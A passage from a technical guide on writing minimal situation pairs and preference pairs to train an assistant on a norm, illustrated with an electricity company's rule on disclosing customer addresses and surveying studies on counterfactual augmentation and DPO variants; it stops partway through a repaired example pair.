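$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\ \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\ \sigma_s^2 I)$$

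This means that the robust features scatter around $\mu_r$ when the label is $+1$ and around $-\mu_r$ when it is $-1$, with $\sigma_r$ setting the amount of scatter. The spurious features do the same around $\mu_s$ and $-\mu_s$. The learner predicts the label with a weighted sum of the features, and chooses the weights $\hat{w}$ that minimize the squared error:

$$\hat{w} = \mathrm{Cov}(x,x)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$$

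$\mathrm{Cov}(x,x)$ measures how the features vary together, and $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$ measures how each varies with the label. Robust and spurious features enter the formula in the same way. With one feature of each kind, both with strength 1 ($\mu_r=\mu_s=1$) and $\sigma=1$, each gets a weight of 1/3.

An ideal edit flips the label and shifts the robust features by $-2y\mu_r$, to where they would normally be for the new label, but leaves the spurious features unchanged. Each original in which a spurious feature appears with the label $+1$ now has a copy in which it appears with $-1$. The spurious feature's covariances with the label and the robust feature fall to zero, so its weight does too. The robust feature's weight rises to 1/2, its value without the spurious feature.

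The editors only need to leave the spurious features unchanged, which they can do without knowing which features those are. This is the method's main attraction for teaching norms, because a developer can usually say what should decide a case but can't list everything that happens to correlate with the right answer.

### A norm whose editors change consent and never change harm

The same argument predicts a failure. Suppose the electricity company relaxes its norm to let the assistant give a customer's address to someone else if the customer has consented and the disclosure would not endanger anyone. Consent and the absence of danger are both robust features. Politeness is a spurious feature, but in the company's old messages it is correlated with requests that the assistant should grant.

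Now suppose the record has a line stating whether the customer has authorized the person who is asking. Editors who need to change the right action will soon notice that flipping this line is the quickest way to do it. If they do this every time, danger never changes when the label does. To the learner, danger then looks exactly like politeness. Joshi and He's model gives these weights if all three features have strength 1 and the same scatter:

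| Training data | Consent | No danger | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Originals, plus edits that change consent and danger together | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Originals, plus edits that change only consent | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Training on consent-only edits removes the model's weight on politeness, as intended, but also its weight on danger. This can make the model worse than one trained on the unedited originals. On new requests where politeness no longer predicts the right action, the average squared difference from the ideal model's predictions is 0.10 with the originals and 0.17 with consent-only edits.

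Joshi and He prove a general version for the case where robust and spurious features are equally strong overall. In their result, partial editing does worse than no editing if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the robust features' squared strength. Their proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, which exists because both depend on the label. Including it lowers the cutoff to 50%, so partial editing can still do worse than none.

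The norm is stricter than the linear model, in which strong evidence of consent can outweigh some danger. It requires the assistant to decline whenever there is danger, so changing consent changes the right action only when there is none. Every correct consent pair therefore describes two situations without danger, and the rule "share whenever the customer has consented" fits every such pair. A model that learns this rule will give a customer's address to a former partner whom the customer authorized two years ago and has since reported for threats.

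Real edits show a milder form of the problem. Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' inference examples by type of edit and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on 700 originals and 700 revisions of a single type. Compared with training on 1,400 unedited examples, training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%. But it lowered accuracy on word replacements from 75.2% to 67.8%, and on edits involving negation from 69.3% to 55.0%.

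Training on other types of edit helped more broadly. In a dataset of yes-or-no questions, training on word replacements helped with every type of edit tested. Mixing in more types of edit may be one remedy for narrow gains, since it raised accuracy on text from new sources when the researchers kept the total at 1,400 examples. Another may be to combine the edits with many ordinary examples. When edits of one type made up only 10% of 7,000 examples, the losses on other types mostly disappeared, presumably because the ordinary examples still showed the features that the editors had ignored.

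### When edits create misleading features of their own

Editors also tend to reuse the same words, such as "not", which is an easy way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise. Words like "no" and "not" were already associated with contradictions in the original inference data, and Joshi and He found that the edits strengthened the association. On natural test examples that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the augmented data, compared with 63.3% after training on unedited examples. If the electricity company's editors keep writing "has not authorized this person", the assistant could learn to decline whenever it sees "not", even in a note that the customer has not withdrawn permission.

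In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether the edits helped more than additional ordinary examples would. They trained RoBERTa separately on about 8,300 of Kaushik and colleagues' inference examples, on 8,300 ordinary examples, and on the 1,700 originals alone, then tested each model on MultiNLI, a dataset for the same task with text from ten other sources. The model trained on the augmented data did better than the one trained on the originals but no better than the one trained on ordinary examples. It did worse than both on a test that adds an irrelevant negation to each hypothesis.

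Huang and colleagues attribute part of this to lower variety. Five versions of one scene contain less new language than five different scenes, and the augmented set had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. They see no obvious value in paying crowdworkers to write edits for training if an edit takes as long to write as a new example.

This is consistent with the original results. Kaushik and colleagues found large gains in inference on revised test examples, where small changes decide the answer, while Huang and colleagues found no gain on a broad range of new text. A developer teaching a norm cares about both, because the assistant has to notice a one-line change in the record and handle requests that look nothing like the training data. The pairs should therefore supplement varied examples. Replacing those examples with pairs reduces breadth, and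 Joshi and He found that this does more harm as the amount of data grows. In inference, augmented data beat ordinary data on MultiNLI only below about 2,000 examples.

Training on edited examples can also make a model flag too much harmless text. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) studied classifiers for sexism and hate speech. The edits turned offensive posts into inoffensive ones and, for hate speech, also turned inoffensive posts into offensive ones. The test posts came from other datasets and mentioned women, ethnic groups or other identities, many of them harmlessly. The table gives BERT's F1 score, which is higher when a classifier catches offensive posts without flagging harmless ones (1 is perfect), and its false positive rate, the share of harmless posts it flagged.

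| Task | F1, originals | F1, with edits | False positives, originals | False positives, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.57 | 0.65 | 16% | 37% |
| Hate speech | 0.60 | 0.65 | 36% | 43% |

The classifiers improved overall because they caught many more offensive posts, but they also flagged more harmless ones. False positives probably rose because editors often changed a post's label by changing its identity words, which taught the classifiers to treat those words as offensive. On HateCheck, a separate hate speech test, false positives instead fell from 24% to 8%. Editors had often changed emotional words in the hate speech data, which may have helped BERT recognize friendly remarks about minorities. Mixing edits to identity words with other kinds of edits reduced the bias in hate speech detection on both tests, and did so without lowering F1 on HateCheck.

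The equivalent mistake for the electricity company's assistant is over-refusal. If every declined request in the pairs mentions a stranger and no granted request does, the assistant may refuse a verified customer who writes, "A stranger keeps getting my bills. What address do you have for me?"

### Using the difference between the two sides as a training signal

All of these experiments mixed the originals and revisions together, so training treated the two sides of a pair as unrelated examples. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, argue that this throws away useful information. Their method, gradient supervision, adds a term to the loss:

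$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GS}} = 1 - \frac{g_i\cdot(x_j-x_i)}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two sides of a pair, each turned into a list of numbers, and the model's output should be higher for $x_j$. The gradient $g_i$ is the direction in which a small change to $x_i$ would raise the output fastest, and $x_j-x_i$ is the change the editor made. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $x_j-x_i$. The term is zero when they point the same way and two when they point in opposite directions. A classifier that responds to politeness when the editor changed consent would have a high loss even if it labeled both sides correctly.

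Teney and colleagues tested this with small models trained on Kaushik and colleagues' datasets. The figures are accuracy percentages. MultiNLI has three labels, so random guessing is right about a third of the time.

| Training | Revised reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 55.3 | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
| Originals and edits | 88.7 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
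| The same, with gradient supervision | 91.2 | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
| The same, but with randomly matched pairs | 52.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

Correct pairing clearly matters for sentiment, since random pairs ruined the classifier. The evidence is weaker for inference. Adding edited examples in the ordinary way lowered accuracy on MultiNLI. Gradient supervision recovered the lost accuracy, but it recovered most of it with random pairs too, so only about one point of the improvement depended on correct pairing.

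*PairCFR* (2024) and *SALAD* (2025) instead use label-changing edits in contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent examples with different labels differently. Gradient supervision would need some adapting for an assistant, because an assistant outputs text rather than a single score. One could use the difference between the log-probabilities of sharing and declining as that score.

### Asking which circumstances change the right action

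Editors who start from a finished text tend to make the easiest change. Another approach is to start from a behavior and ask people when it would be acceptable. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) did this for everyday social norms. Annotators saw a setting and a behavior, such as drinking coffee in a café, and described when the behavior would be expected, when it would be okay, and when it would be unexpected. For example, a customer may drink coffee there, but a barista at work should not.

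The annotators built each set of circumstances from menus covering the environment, people's roles, their attributes (such as age) and what else they were doing. They could add their own entries and combine several, which matters because circumstances interact. For example, a waiter may drink a soda, and people may generally drink soda while they work, but a waiter shouldn't drink one while serving. The collection has about 155,000 norms, with an average of 2.6 conditions each.

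The menus are the most useful part for someone writing situation pairs, because they list features that annotators might never think to edit. A menu for the electricity company would include both consent and danger. The "okay" category is also useful because it separates what the assistant may do from what it must do. Annotators can't record that difference if they can only choose between "share" and "decline".

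The entries are not minimal pairs, because the expected and unexpected versions of a behavior can differ in several ways, so a model can't always tell which difference mattered. The labels are also uncertain. In a sample reviewed by other people, the majority judged only 55% of the situations correct, partly because annotators knew different customs. All the annotators lived in the United States, and Ziems and colleagues warn against using the norms as advice.

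NormBank gave mixed results as training data. A RoBERTa classifier trained on it predicted the three categories with 75% accuracy for combinations of setting and behavior it had not seen. When a model was trained on NormBank first, its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 71.1% on a separate test of moral dilemmas, but only from 68.3% to 68.7% on a test of judging who was in the wrong in real-life anecdotes. Ziems and colleagues did not compare this kind of data with data made through minimal edits.

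### Edits written by language models

Language models can write edits far faster than people, but the edits don't always change the label. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with those of three models as training data for sexism and hate speech classifiers. Human edits were the most effective, with ChatGPT's a close second. Two of the researchers then labeled samples of the model-written edits without seeing the originals. In these samples, 14% of ChatGPT's sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits did not change the label. Flan-T5, a smaller model, changed a claim that men are more willing than women to take risks into one that men are less willing, which is still a stereotype.

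A failed edit can do more harm than just wasting an example. In *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, Plyler, Green and Chi (2022) describe a beer review that praises both smell and taste, in a dataset where the label should depend only on smell. Making the smell awful and flipping the label breaks the misleading link between taste and the label. But if the edit changes the taste by mistake and the label still flips, it breaks the link with smell and preserves the misleading one. In their analysis, when smell and taste predict the label equally well, the edits help only if fewer than half contain this mistake. When taste is the weaker predictor, the mistake has to be rarer still. A language model told to turn an acceptable request into an unacceptable one might make a similar mistake by making the sender rude and leaving the authorization unchanged.

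Newer methods address these failures. *iFlip* (2026) gives the model feedback on its attempts and lets it try again. This nearly doubled the rate of successful label changes compared with a single attempt, but it made larger edits and used much more computation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) targets known problems by finding the two-word phrases most closely tied to one label and having a language model write examples in which they appear with a different label.

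The benefits in training have been modest. *Macro* (2026) tested edits by Google's Gemma 3 model on two multilingual classification tasks and found that ordinary fine-tuning provided most of the improvement. The best edits added a little on both tasks, and a weaker set lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that on one of the same tasks, training on model-written edits generally made classifiers better at handling human-written edits.

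The closest recent test on models that write free text involves answering questions from a passage. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate a 7-billion-parameter one, using between 16 and 256 examples. In the paired version, half of the examples used passages that GPT-4o-mini had edited to support a different answer, and the larger model had to confirm that each edit worked. With the same total number of examples, the paired version raised the average F1 score (here, word overlap with the correct answer) from 66.2 to 67.7. On other datasets, the score rose from 57.1 to 57.8. The largest gain, from 49.2 to 53.6, came when the researchers swapped the answer in the test passages, which resembles the edits used in training.

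Even these gains may overstate the value of the edits. The comparison model trained on the examples the larger model was least certain about, and Kehelella and Dutta found that such examples make poor training data. The paired version used half as many of them, so it might have done somewhat better even with ordinary examples in place of the edits.

Researchers have therefore only partly repeated the classifier results on newer models, and those models are small by the standards of late 2026. None of these studies trained an assistant to follow a norm, and no one appears to have rerun Huang and colleagues' equal-size comparison on a frontier model. The gains might be smaller there. With the same inference data, Joshi and He found that augmentation helped BERT slightly on MultiNLI (60.2% versus 59.7%) but hurt the better-pretrained RoBERTa (70.0% versus 73.8%). But Baines and colleagues' shipping-clerk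 models had up to 110 billion parameters and still needed examples that separated the charter from the price. A model can't learn from more pretraining whether a particular company cares more about consent or politeness, though it may learn what "not" means.

### Rules for writing the pairs

A writer can begin by listing the features that determine what the norm requires, then write pairs for each one. Before changing one feature, the writer should set the others so that the change can alter the right action. In the electricity company example, one request can produce several related situations. In the base version, a customer's brother politely asks for the customer's address, the record shows that the customer has authorized him, and nothing suggests danger.

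| Change to the base version | Right action |
|---|---|
| None | share |
| The customer has not authorized him | decline |
| A recent note reports that he has threatened the customer | decline |
| Both of these changes | decline |
| His message is curt | share |
| He mentions that a stranger has been getting the customer's mail | share |

The base version forms a situation pair with each of the next two versions. Together, these pairs show that consent alone is not enough. The version with both changes shows that restoring consent does not make a dangerous disclosure acceptable.

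Everything else should stay fixed, including length, tone and the order of the facts, as long as both situations still make sense. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that looser edits produced better sentiment classifiers than minimal ones, provided the edited text stayed fairly similar to the original. If a new fact changes what the sender would naturally write, it is better to adjust the message than to leave a contradiction in it.

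Some pairs should differ only in details that don't affect the right action. In the last two rows of the table, those details are tone and a suspicious-sounding word. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* adds similar pairs when training reward models, because edits to relevant features often change irrelevant ones by accident. Pairs like these also limit over-refusal, since they show the assistant helping in situations that look slightly alarming.

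It helps to create some pairs by editing a request to grant into one to decline, and others the opposite way. BERT could tell Kaushik and colleagues' revised reviews from the originals 77% of the time, so a model may be able to detect edits. If every request to decline is an edited version of one to grant, a model could learn to decline whatever looks edited. It also helps to express the same change in different ways. "Not authorized", "permission expired in March" and "the customer removed him from the account" all describe a lack of consent, but only the first contains "not", so using all three makes it harder for a model to rely on that word. Counting how often common words appear on each side of the pairs will catch many of these patterns before training.

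Someone who hasn't seen the intended answer should decide the right action for each version. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues discovered this way how often ChatGPT's edits had failed. For a norm, the check also reveals cases where reasonable people disagree about what the rule requires. Writers should also mix the pairs with a larger number of varied, ordinary examples, because even careful editors will miss some of the features that matter.

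## Writing an acceptable and an unacceptable action for the same situation

The two responses in an action pair address the same situation and should differ as little as possible except in whether they follow the norm. The unacceptable response is usually harder to write because it has to break the norm without adding other faults. If it is also rude, sloppy or useless, a model can lower its loss by learning to avoid those faults instead of learning the norm.

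### Two ways to reach one goal

Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, tackled this problem by giving the main character of each story a goal that both actions achieve. Their dataset contains 12,000 stories by crowdworkers, each seven sentences long. One of them goes roughly like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Norm | It's good to rescue an animal |
| Situation | Jan is discussing a new pet with her family |
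| Intention | Jan wants a dog |
| Moral action | She adopts one from the county shelter |
| Moral consequence | She saves a dog that the shelter would have put down |
| Immoral action | She buys one from a puppy mill |
| Immoral consequence | Her purchase supports the mistreatment of animals |

The researchers told workers to make both actions plausible ways of meeting the goal and to avoid loaded words such as "steal" and "assaulted", because those words alone would reveal which action was immoral. Moral and immoral actions both average about 15 words, so length doesn't distinguish them.

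Other clues remained, since a RoBERTa classifier that saw only the action could tell whether it was moral 79% to 84% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the test stories. Adding the norm, situation and intention raised accuracy to between 90% and 93%, and adding the consequence too raised it to 99%. Accuracy was almost as high when the classifier saw the consequence without the norm or situation, because workers tended to give good actions good outcomes and bad actions bad ones. A developer who extends an action pair to show what happened next, such as the stranger turning up at the customer's house, would create the same shortcut.

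The researchers also tested whether models could infer the norm from the two actions. They trained T5, a Google language model, on 10,000 of the stories. Human judges found that 71% of the norms it wrote adequately explained the contrast. Adding the situation and intention didn't help (69%), and adding the consequences helped only a little (74%). Today's much larger models would presumably do better, but the pairs themselves cause some of the difficulty. Jan's two actions fit "don't give money to cruel breeders" just as well as "rescue animals". In another story, James shows respect for his coworkers by eating a salad at his desk and disrespect by eating curry, which many readers would not recognize as a moral contrast. Like a demonstration, a single action pair can fit several rules, so a norm needs several pairs that break it in different ways.

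Models of that time also struggled to write the actions. When the researchers gave Facebook's BART model a norm, it succeeded 69% of the time at writing an action that followed the norm and 62% of the time at writing one that broke it. Generating ten candidates and keeping the one a classifier rated highest raised the combined rate from 66% to 83%.

### Four ways to make a preference pair

Developers who need tens of thousands of pairs can't write every response by hand, so they get most of them from language models. They can do this in four main ways:

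- Sample two responses from the model in training (on-policy responses) and have a judge, either a person or another model, pick the better one.
- Take two responses from other models and have a judge pick the better one.
- Use the model's own response as the rejected one and a stronger model's answer as the chosen one.
- Sample a response from the model and have a stronger model revise it just enough to fix what is wrong. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one.

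Sampling from the model exposes its real mistakes, but only if it makes them often enough. If the electricity company's assistant gives strangers the address 2% of the time, only about 4% of its sampled pairs will contain one refusal and one disclosure. Nearly all the rest will contain two refusals, and the judge will have to choose between them by something else, such as tone. Other models may disclose the address more often, though perhaps in words the assistant would never use. It is easy to pair a strong model's refusal with a weaker model's disclosure, but the two will also differ in vocabulary, length and layout.

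Revision keeps more of the text the same. The precursor of this method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The model criticizes its own answer using a written principle, then rewrites it to make it safer. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) cite this work, but for their own method, CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), they ask for the smallest revision that improves the answer.

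Asking a model to revise its answer does not always improve it. In *PopAlign*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made pairs in six ways and had GPT-4 choose the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 chose the revised answer over the original only 55.5% of the time, whereas it chose a 34-billion-parameter model's answer over a 6-billion-parameter model's 88% of the time. The revising model had been given only a general request to improve its own answer, and the failed revisions were often just longer. The most reliable method, at 91.5%, had the model think about what would make an answer good or bad before writing each one. For pairs that teach a norm, this suggests telling the reviser exactly which rule the answer broke.

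Sometimes a developer already has two responses that differ too much, such as a lawyer's refusal and the assistant's chatty disclosure. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a remedy in which a model edits only the objectionable parts of the rejected response, using the chosen response as a guide. The edited version then replaces the original chosen response.

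### A comparison on the same prompts

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared all four methods by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset. When GPT-4-turbo judged answers, it picked the clearest, most correct and most engaging one. When it revised answers, it improved them in those same respects and copied the parts that needed no correction. The researchers discarded revisions that changed an answer's length too much. For the responses from other models, they used UltraFeedback's existing judgments. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of the winning responses.

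They measured how similar the two responses in each pair were by dividing the number of distinct tokens that appear in both by the number that appear in either. They also counted the single-character edits needed to turn one response into the other.

| Pairs | Shared tokens | Character edits |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 |
| Own samples, judged | 39% | 1,258 |
| Other models' responses, judged | 18% | 1,203 |
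| Unrevised strong answer | 24% | 1,607 |

The revised pairs are the closest, but only slightly closer than two samples from the same model, and they differ much more than *pin* and *bin* do. In one example, the model miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table. The revision corrected the count but also dropped a closing question and added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

The researchers trained on each dataset with five objectives. One was SFT on the chosen responses alone, which turns the pairs into demonstrations, and another was DPO. The other three address how good the better response is, which a preference pair leaves out. Suppose the chosen responses score 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6, but the model's own answers already score 9. Making the chosen responses more likely could then make the model worse.

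Anchored preference optimization (APO) lets the developer decide which way the probabilities should move. Write $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the changes in log-probability, $h_\theta$ in the DPO loss, of the chosen and rejected responses. The two versions of APO are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\beta h_w) + \sigma(\beta h_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\beta h_w) - \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_w - h_l]\big)$$

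APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits chosen responses that are better than what the model writes. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more, which suits chosen responses that are worse than what the model writes. DPO constrains only the gap between $h_w$ and $h_l$, so the probability of the chosen response can fall, which is called likelihood displacement. The fifth objective, KTO-pair, resembles APO-zero but measures each response's change against the model's overall drift from the reference model instead of against zero.

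The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, in editions from June and August 2024. Before this training, the model scored 41.45% and 40.5% on them. The researchers trained the model for 18 passes through each dataset and tested it after every pass. The table gives changes in percentage points for the best of the 18 results and for their average. It also gives the change on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model and a formula corrects for length. The last column is the change in average answer length, in characters.

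| Pairs | Objective | June, best | June, average | August, best | August, average | AlpacaEval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision | DPO | 0.55 | −1.68 | 5.05 | 2.77 | 2.65 | 966 |
| | KTO-pair | 2.15 | 0.79 | 4.65 | 2.92 | 4.33 | 160 |
| | SFT | 0.65 | −0.91 | 2.70 | 0.92 | −0.47 | 6,108 |
| | APO-zero | 7.65 | 2.93 | 5.95 | 4.39 | 5.08 | 520 |
| | APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −1.20 | −3.61 | −6.30 | 2,559 |
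| Own samples, judged | DPO | 4.00 | 0.56 | 5.20 | 2.71 | 4.98 | 341 |
| | KTO-pair | 2.45 | −0.51 | 5.05 | 1.13 | 3.02 | 452 |
| | SFT | 0.65 | −0.91 | 4.20 | 2.55 | 1.34 | 156 |
| | APO-zero | 4.65 | 0.02 | 5.35 | 2.19 | 5.51 | 484 |
| | APO-down | 3.65 | 1.60 | 4.25 | 3.06 | 7.63 | 386 |
| Other models' responses, judged | DPO | 1.10 | −0.74 | 4.30 | 2.85 | 2.94 | −158 |
| | KTO-pair | −1.00 | −2.89 | 4.05 | 1.18 | −5.69 | −437 |
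| | SFT | −1.95 | −1.63 | 2.85 | 0.42 | −22.29 | 12,669 |
| | APO-zero | 0.80 | −1.99 | 4.65 | 1.26 | −2.42 | −395 |
| | APO-down | 2.70 | 0.64 | 4.80 | 3.52 | 2.40 | −203 |
| Unrevised strong answer | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 | −2.89 | 597 |
| | KTO-pair | −1.20 | −5.21 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 153 |
| | SFT | 2.45 | 0.49 | 5.05 | 2.73 | 6.99 | 1,883 |
| | APO-zero | −1.70 | −2.72 | −4.85 | −12.02 | 0.89 | 243 |
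| | APO-down | −6.50 | −12.51 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 1.87 | 10,001 |

A few entries look like misprints. For SFT on other models' responses, the best June result is below the average, which is impossible. Two datasets have identical June results for SFT, and the August results for APO-zero and APO-down on unrevised strong answers may be swapped.

Minimal revisions with APO-zero gave the largest gain, 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. With plain DPO, the same pairs raised the score by only 0.55 points on the June questions, while judged samples raised it by 4.00. On the August questions, DPO did about equally well with both (5.05 and 5.20), so the June result is only weak evidence that DPO can't use revised pairs.

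Each row reports the best of 18 results, which inflates every score. By average score, minimal revisions with APO-zero still rank first, but they lead the best result from any other dataset by only 1.3 points in June and 0.9 in August. The June edition has 988 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

The unrevised strong answers produced a much larger effect. Training on them with DPO made the model worse even at its best checkpoint, by 5.00 and 3.10 points, while SFT on the same chosen responses improved it by 2.45 and 5.05 points. Of the four sets, including the revised answers, this one gave the best SFT results in both editions but the worst DPO results. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that contrastive training will reinforce any difference between the two responses, and many differences between a strong model's answer and Llama's may have nothing to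 do with quality. They also found that the probabilities of held-out responses changed in much the same way for revised and unrevised pairs, so a developer watching only those curves would have missed the problem.

The ranking was different on AlpacaEval, where judged samples came first (7.63), followed by SFT on the unrevised strong answers (6.99) and minimal revisions (5.08). D'Oosterlinck and colleagues put more weight on MixEval-Hard because its questions have known answers. They also suspect that AlpacaEval's length correction fails for models that always write long answers.

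Neither benchmark measures whether a model follows a norm. More than half of the 7.65-point gain came from 267 trivia questions, on which the score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the score fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The experiment supports the argument that irrelevant differences make a pair less useful, but it doesn't show how much minimal revision would help an assistant keep an address private.

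### How far apart the responses should be

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, isolated one reason why pairing responses from a strong model and a weak one works badly. For each of 60,000 prompts, they paired a response from Gemma-2-9B with one from the weaker Mistral-7B. The preferred response was always Gemma's in one dataset, while in the other it was chosen using a reward model and was Gemma's about 70% of the time. They trained two small Llama models with DPO. The table shows the percentage of AlpacaEval comparisons each model won, corrected for length.

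| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Gemma over Mistral, always | 13.3 | 10.3 |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model decides | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Best and worst of five own samples | 22.4 | 22.8 |

The second and third rows use the same texts, and only about 30% of the labels differ. Some of those labels were probably wrong when Gemma always won. But always choosing Gemma also makes every habit of that model a perfect predictor of the label. For example, Gemma used more emojis, and the trained models picked up its style. Two models were each scored on four benchmarks, and training on the labels that always favored Gemma lowered six of the eight scores below those of the untrained models.

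Huang and Goyal propose a measure for finding better pairs:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

The numerator grows with the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses, $r_w$ and $r_l$. In the denominator, $e$ is the number of token edits between the responses, and $p$ is the gap between the log-probabilities that the starting model gives them. A pair scores highly if a small change in the text makes a large difference in quality. Across the training sets, average DCRM correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone.

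A moderate gap in quality can work better than a large one, though. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score responses from 0 to 9, then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs with different score gaps. On average across several benchmarks, gaps of 2 or 3 beat gaps of 1 by 1.29 points and gaps of 4 or more by 5.42 points. They suggest that small gaps are mostly noise and that large ones are too easy to learn much from. With the gaps held constant, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. The scores reflect general quality, but the results support using an unacceptable response that a competent and well-meaning employee might have written.

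Results also depend on which model writes each response in a pair. He et al. got their best results when every pair had one response from the model being trained and one from another model, and either could be the preferred response. Training on these pairs gave an average score of 29.39 across three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.37 when the model's own response was always preferred, and to 15.88 when it was always rejected.

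Minimal revision has a milder version of this last problem, because the rejected response is always the model's own and the chosen response always contains another model's edits. A developer can avoid it by making half the pairs in the opposite direction, editing an acceptable response from the model into an unacceptable one.

Researchers still disagree about whether the rejected response should be much worse than the chosen one or only slightly different. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, approach the question by deriving an ideal source of rejected responses for DPO. If the chosen responses come from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the developer wants to reach a target model $\pi^*$, the rejected ones should have probabilities

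$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\rho(y)^{\beta}, \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The ratio $\rho(y)$ is large for responses that the target model would give less often than the starting model does. Suppose the two models differ only in how often they disclose the address. The ratio is then the same for every disclosure, so the formula makes disclosures more common without changing their wording. The ideal rejected disclosures therefore read just like the ones the assistant already writes. This result applies to a whole dataset under idealized assumptions, but it gives little support for writing deliberately clumsy violations.

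### Pairs that fall on both sides of the norm

The best evidence about norms in particular comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset in which people compared pairs of responses to prompts that are often harmful. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) kept only the 5,406 pairs, out of 63,094, in which one response was labeled safe and the other unsafe. The remaining pairs presumably contain two safe or two unsafe responses, so the preference between them does not depend on whether a response is safe.

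They trained two models with DPO on each set, then sent the models harmful requests with instructions not to use the usual refusal phrases. The table shows how often the models gave harmful help.

| Training pairs | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 29.7% |
| 63,094 original | 9.9% | 12.5% |
| 5,406 filtered | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Training on the filtered pairs, less than a tenth of the data, worked better than training on all of it. Filtered pairs also did better at equal sizes. After training on 2,000 pairs, Qwen gave harmful help 12.8% of the time if the pairs were filtered and 26.3% if they were original. With 100 pairs, the results were almost the same. Each result except the 100-pair comparison comes from a single training run.

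Guan and colleagues selected pairs by their safety labels, not by how similar the two responses were. Their result therefore supports choosing pairs in which one response follows the norm and the other violates it, but it doesn't show whether the two should otherwise be as similar as possible. Over-refusal may explain part of the improvement on the smaller model, Qwen, which refused 69.2% of harmless requests after training on the filtered pairs, up from 47.6%. Llama also improved, but its refusal rate on harmless requests fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%.

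### Repairing a badly written pair

Suppose a stranger asks the electricity company's assistant for the address on an account, and a developer writes this action pair in a hurry:

| Side | Response |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | "I'm so sorry, but I'm not able to share account details, because we take our customers' privacy very seriously. I'd be glad to pass on a message for you. Is there anything else I can help with today?" |
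| Unacceptable | "its 14 mill lane, not sure why u need it" |

Only the second response breaks the norm, but a model could tell them apart in many other ways:

- The acceptable response has 38 words and the unacceptable one has 10.
- Only the acceptable response apologizes.
- One is courteous and the other is faintly suspicious of the sender.
- One has normal spelling and capital letters and the other doesn't.
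- Only the acceptable response gives a reason.
- Only the acceptable response offers to pass on a message.
- Only the acceptable response ends with a question.

A reward model could rank this pair correctly using any one of these features. The unacceptable response is also unlike anything the assistant would write, so making it less likely would change little. The repaired version gives both sides the same opening, offer and closing question, and 30 words each:

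| Side | Response |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | "Thanks for getting in touch. I can't give out the address on this account, but I can pass a message to the customer. Would you like me to do that?" |
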